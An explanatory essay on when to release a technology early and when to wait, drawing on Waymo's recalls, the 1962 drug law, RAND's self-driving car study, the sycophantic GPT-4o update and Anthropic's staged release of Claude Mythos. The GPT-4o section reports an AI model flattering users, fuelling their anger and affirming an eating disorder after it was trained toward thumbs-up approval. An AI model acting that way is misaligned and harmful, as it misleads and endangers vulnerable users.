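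A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, so Waymo can change thousands of cars without touching them, but the update does not always fix the problem. The school bus investigation began in October 2025 after one incident in Georgia. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) thought other incidents were very likely to have happened. Waymo finished updating its software on November 17. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

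Waymo's problems in construction zones followed the same pattern. It recalled its cars in June 2026 after several drove past signs closing a ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Later, three more entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt near the construction site. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

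The ban covers only the roads where Waymo's cars had gone wrong, and it will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo can still earn money on city streets, whereas Cruise lost its income when it lost all its driverless permits in the state at once. A limited penalty like Waymo's makes it easier for a company to admit a fault, because doing so does not put the whole business at risk.

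### Caution or money

Waymo seems to have survived because it moved slowly. It spent years in Phoenix before expanding to other cities. Cruise stopped only 16 months after it started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, and in that time it had also begun service in other cities.

But Waymo could afford to be slow. In 2023 Cruise lost about $2.7 billion, more than a quarter of the net profit of its owner, General Motors. The same loss would have been under 4% of the profit of Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo. Cruise's $10 billion would have paid for many more months of testing, but General Motors was less patient than Alphabet, which made waiting riskier. Waymo had also started four years earlier than Cruise, so it may have had better technology as well as more time. The effects of caution and funding can't be fully separated without an example of a rich company that rushed,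 or a poor one that went slowly and survived.

Waymo now plans to grow much faster, from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it borrowed in the autumn, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If each car drives as much as it does now, Waymo would have to cut incidents per mile by 80% to keep the total number from rising. The school bus and construction zone repairs fell far short of that reduction. The total matters because regulators and the public respond to incidents they hear about, not to rates per mile.

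## What is lost by waiting to release a technology

Waymo worked on its cars for eleven years before it opened a driverless service to the public. During that time people kept driving themselves, and some died in crashes that a good robotaxi would have avoided. Nobody can identify these victims, so their deaths never lead to an inquiry or a recall. Waiting can also delay the discovery of faults, because some appear only when many people use a product.

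### The drug law that followed thalidomide

Around 1960, doctors in Europe gave pregnant women a new sleeping pill, thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve it, though some American doctors had received it for experiments. Senator Estes Kefauver was then struggling to pass a bill against overpriced drugs of doubtful value. According to a former FDA official writing in Asterisk, Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post in July 1962. Congress passed a revised bill in October.

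Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The new law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over tests on people. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) notes that the main changes concerned effectiveness, although the law is commonly thought to be about safety. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old rules, but American patients had received the drug in tests, which the new law did address.

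In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to calculate whether patients gained from the law. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell sharply after the law passed.

| Period | New drugs per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39.0 |
| 1955–58 | 42.0 |
| 1959–62 | 43.5 |
| 1963–66 | 17.0 |
| 1967–70 | 15.3 |

Peltzman used figures from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. From this relationship, he estimated that without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than they actually did.

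Because the missing drugs might have been useless, Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. If a patient would pay up to $10 for a prescription that costs $6, the surplus is $4. Each year's new drugs produced a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million a year after it. The $42 million difference recurs for as long as people use the drugs, so at a 10% discount rate, each year's missing drugs cost patients about $420 million.

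That figure depends on the assumption that buyers before 1962 knew what the drugs were worth. If advertising had misled them, they would have stopped buying the useless drugs after a few years. But new drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman concluded that buyers had wasted little money. Overall, he judged that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

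### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

The forecast of 41 drugs a year rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the forecast depends on a recovery. If the number had stayed at 27, the law would account for about 11 missing drugs a year instead of 25. But a comparison with Britain supports a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

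The assumption that patients learn from experience is also doubtful. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power* (2010), calls drugs "credence goods" because a patient who recovers can't know whether the drug was the cause, so a useless drug might keep its market share for years. Peltzman had some evidence that doctors do learn. American Medical Association experts assessed 80 drugs from 1960–62 and doubted the effectiveness or value for money of 16, which lost about 13% of their market share each year. They had similar doubts about only 9 of 94 drugs from 1964–70, which suggests the law may also have halved the proportion of poor drugs.

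Peltzman's paper leaves out safety and the rare drugs that do exceptional harm, such as thalidomide, or exceptional good. He covered these in separate work and concluded that they raised the law's net cost.

### Whether the regulator created the market

Carpenter's broader answer to critics of the FDA, in *Confidence Games* (2010), is that regulation makes some markets possible. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation (Ep. 121)* (2021), he argued that without a regulator, companies would have little reason to pay for proper trials. They could rely on advertising to sell their drugs, as sellers of patent medicines did in the nineteenth century. Bad drugs could then drive out good ones, the same problem Akerlof described in the market for used cars.

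*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) turned the argument into a mathematical model. A company has an uncertain estimate of its product's quality, and a regulator sets a higher standard than the company would. Suppose the evidence so far is equivalent to 2 successes in 6 trials, or 33%, and the regulator requires 36%. The company would sell the product at once if there were no regulator, but now it has to pay for another test. A success raises the estimate to 3 in 7, or 43%, and the regulator approves the product. A failure lowers it to 2 in 7, or 29%, and the product stays off the market. In the model, buyers benefit from information the company would not otherwise have produced, so they use more of the product. This happens even if regulation hardly improves average quality.

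The model by Carpenter and his co-authors leaves out some costs of regulation, so it cannot show that the benefits outweigh the losses Peltzman estimated. Peltzman's figures also allow a rough test of the model. If the 1962 law had made doctors more confident in approved drugs, each drug should have sold better. In the markets he studied, each important new drug took about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law. This is evidence against a large gain in confidence during the 1960s. But the FDA was already checking safety before 1962, so the comparison can't show how drugs would sell without a regulator.

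Carpenter's more recent evidence comes from Covid-19. In the summer of 2020, while politicians were pressing the FDA to approve treatments quickly, at least two surveys found that the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had dropped by 10 to 15 percentage points. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that Britain had approved vaccines faster than the United States and had some of the least vaccine-hesitant people in the world. Carpenter attributed the low hesitancy to British trust in the National Health Service. If he is right, fast approval doesn't reduce confidence when people trust the institution behind it.

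A regulator can also become faster without accepting weaker evidence. In the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag" because new medicines often reached Europeans before Americans. According to Asterisk, the lag has disappeared and the FDA has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world. Companies have paid fees for reviews since 1992, and the FDA more than doubled its staff between 2008 and 2019. The queue for AI approvals that Sacks fears would likewise depend on how many qualified testers the government hired.

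The right amount of evidence also depends on what people lose by waiting. Drug regulators usually accept no more than a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be 24 to 28%, because untreated patients will soon die. A vaccine for healthy children needs much stricter evidence.

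### Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND studied how safe self-driving cars should be before the public may use them. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It covers 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. In nearly all of them, the early release had saved more lives after 15 years. Over 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

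A simplified example with invented numbers shows where such a large gain can come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 35,000 deaths a year, close to the American total for 2015. Self-driving cars could be released early and improve while people use them, or be released ten years later and be 90% safer from the start.

| Decade | Early release: share of driving and safety | Lives saved | Waiting: share of driving and safety | Lives saved |
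|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 10% safer | 3,500 | None | 0 |
| Second | 30%, 50% safer | 52,500 | 10%, 90% safer | 31,500 |
| Third | 60%, 90% safer | 189,000 | 30%, 90% safer | 94,500 |
| Total | | 245,000 | | 126,000 |

Early release saves 119,000 more lives, but only 3,500 of them in the first decade. Most of the gain comes in the third decade, when twice as many people are using the cars because sales started earlier. The result depends on slow adoption. If people took up the safer cars fast enough after a late release that the cars did 60% of the driving in the third decade, as they do after an early release, waiting would save 220,500 lives and the gap would shrink to 24,500. The gap would also shrink if cars improved as fast on test tracks and in simulators as in public use.

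An early crash that turned the public away could reverse the result. Suppose people refuse to use the cars throughout the second decade, and in the third the cars return, again do 10% of driving, and are 90% safer. Early release then saves 35,000 lives, far fewer than waiting. On these numbers, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash is above 57%. A ten-year rejection would be extreme for cars, since Uber was testing again nine months after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. But long rejections have happened with other technologies. Japan stopped recommending the HPV vaccine for almost nine years over a false alarm.

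RAND's rule is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure a 10% reduction in deaths before release. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than people. Waymo's driverless cars took until mid-2026 to drive that far. Showing that a fleet was 10% safer would take more than 20 billion miles. Companies can use injuries and minor crashes instead, which are much more common, but they have to assume that a car that avoids small crashes also avoids fatal ones.

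### What use revealed about GPT-4o

OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. If some faults appear only in use, it is better to find them while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Each release also gives governments and the public time to adapt before the next. This argument depends on AI improving in fairly small steps, so that what a company learns from one version still applies to the next. In 2019, OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 model for nine months for fear of misuse. It later explained that such caution made sense if AI would become powerful in one sudden leap, but that it now expected gradual improvement.

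An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, tested the argument. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

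The fault came partly from learning from users. OpenAI had added a reward in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. This weakened the other rewards that had limited flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

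Public use revealed the problem within days, as OpenAI's argument predicts, but OpenAI could have found it before the release by running a test for sycophancy. Researchers already had such tests, including the one in the 2024 study *Safetywashing*. The trial with users even gave a misleading result. Public use exposes faults that annoy people, such as crashes, much better than faults they enjoy. This flattery came to light because it was so exaggerated that people posted examples online, and a subtler version might have lasted for months.

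OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day but could not undo advice people had already followed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same answer.

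ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them was in a state where such encouragement could do serious harm, the update put 5,000 people at risk. Had OpenAI released it to 1% of users first, 50 people would have been at risk, and five million others could still have noticed the flattery. Unlike patients in a drug trial, whom doctors watch for side effects, these users had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

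Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's detailed explanation to a good engineering report on a service failure. Other laboratories could use OpenAI's explanation to check their own models for the same fault, much as Boeing and Douglas learned from the Comet inquiry.

### When waiting is worth it

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge set out the dilemma named after him, that people often understand a technology's effects only once it is hard to change. He advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. He did not conclude that society should always wait. *Radical Optionality* applies the dilemma to AI laws and recommends that governments now build their ability to regulate.

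*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may prove dangerous. In the model, society learns about the danger over time. For example, if people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster each year, their estimate should fall to 11% after one year without a disaster, 6% after two and 3% after three. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and then, typically, faster and faster.

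Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Rapid improvement raises the benefits of using the technology, but it also raises the damage from a mistake, so society has more reason to find out whether it is safe before relying on it. They also found that companies adopt too fast when other people bear some of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

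The argument for waiting is strongest when waiting is enough to get more information. The Philippine government, for example, could have waited for Sanofi's analysis of its dengue vaccine. With self-driving cars, much of the evidence comes from driving, so a company learns little while its cars are off the road.

An illustrative two-period example combines these conditions. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 in each period that everyone uses it. If it is dangerous, it causes a loss of 30 in the first period that everyone uses it. If people can reverse the harm, they withdraw the technology and lose nothing more. If they can't, they lose another 30 in the next period. The table gives the average result of each choice.

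| Choice in the first period | Harm can be reversed | Harm cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 4 |
| Wait, and testing shows whether it is dangerous | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and testing shows nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Release to a tenth of users | 8.2 | 7.6 |

Full release brings benefits of 20 over the two periods if the technology is safe, or 16 on average after allowing for the chance that it isn't. The expected harm is 6 if people can reverse it and 12 if they can't, which leaves a net benefit of 10 or 4. Waiting gives up the first period's benefits, but if testing works, people use the technology in the second period only if it is safe, which is worth 8 on average.

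So when testing works, the choice between releasing and waiting depends on whether people can reverse the harm. When testing reveals nothing, full release is better than waiting in both columns, because waiting only delays the same risk. A small release is then the best choice if the harm is permanent. This result assumes that a tenth of users are enough to reveal the danger, and that releasing to them causes only a tenth of the harm of a full release. The second assumption would be false if the model helped one of those users start an epidemic.

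AI models fall into both columns, since OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update but no company can recall weights it has published.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

A staged release gives a technology to a few monitored users first, then to more as evidence of its safety grows. Drug companies do this when they test a new medicine on a few dozen people before thousands. In April 2026, Anthropic used a version of this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found flaws that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

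The model also shows that progress can come in large steps. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model scored 97.6% on problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Anthropic's previous best model. Experience with the earlier model would have been a poor guide to what the public could do with this one.

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company gave access to partners in Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool. The later stages in this table come from mythos.one, a site of notes about the model.

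| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, plus more than 40 further organisations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public, with high-risk requests passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Trusted partners, with fewer safeguards in some fields |
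| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | The public, with similar safeguards |

So the public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Ordinary customers can use most of the model's abilities, while Anthropic reserves the riskiest ones for security specialists and researchers it has vetted. How well this works depends on the safeguards that separate the two versions.

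By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). For each flaw, a developer still had to write and test a correction, and users had to install it. Nine weeks is enough for a company that updates its own servers, but many hospitals and factories take much longer to update their machines.

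Willison thought the restriction was necessary, but there are reasonable objections to it. A private company decided who would get a powerful defensive tool first, and it mostly chose large organisations, including some of its own investors and suppliers. Small companies could not use the model to check their own programs, though they did benefit when partners repaired widely used software, such as Linux or a web browser. The restriction also helps only until someone else releases a comparable model without one, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up.

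Restricting the release did not prevent government intervention either. Axios reports that the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, although the public had not yet used the model. Altman later gave a similar reason for slowing AI development more generally, saying that society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

A staged release also reveals only the faults that its first users are likely to encounter. Security engineers at Microsoft are well placed to find out what a model can do to an operating system, but they would probably not have noticed that GPT-4o encouraged people with eating disorders, because they would have asked it about code. To catch that kind of fault, a company has to include some ordinary users in an early stage, tell them what it is testing and watch how the model affects them.
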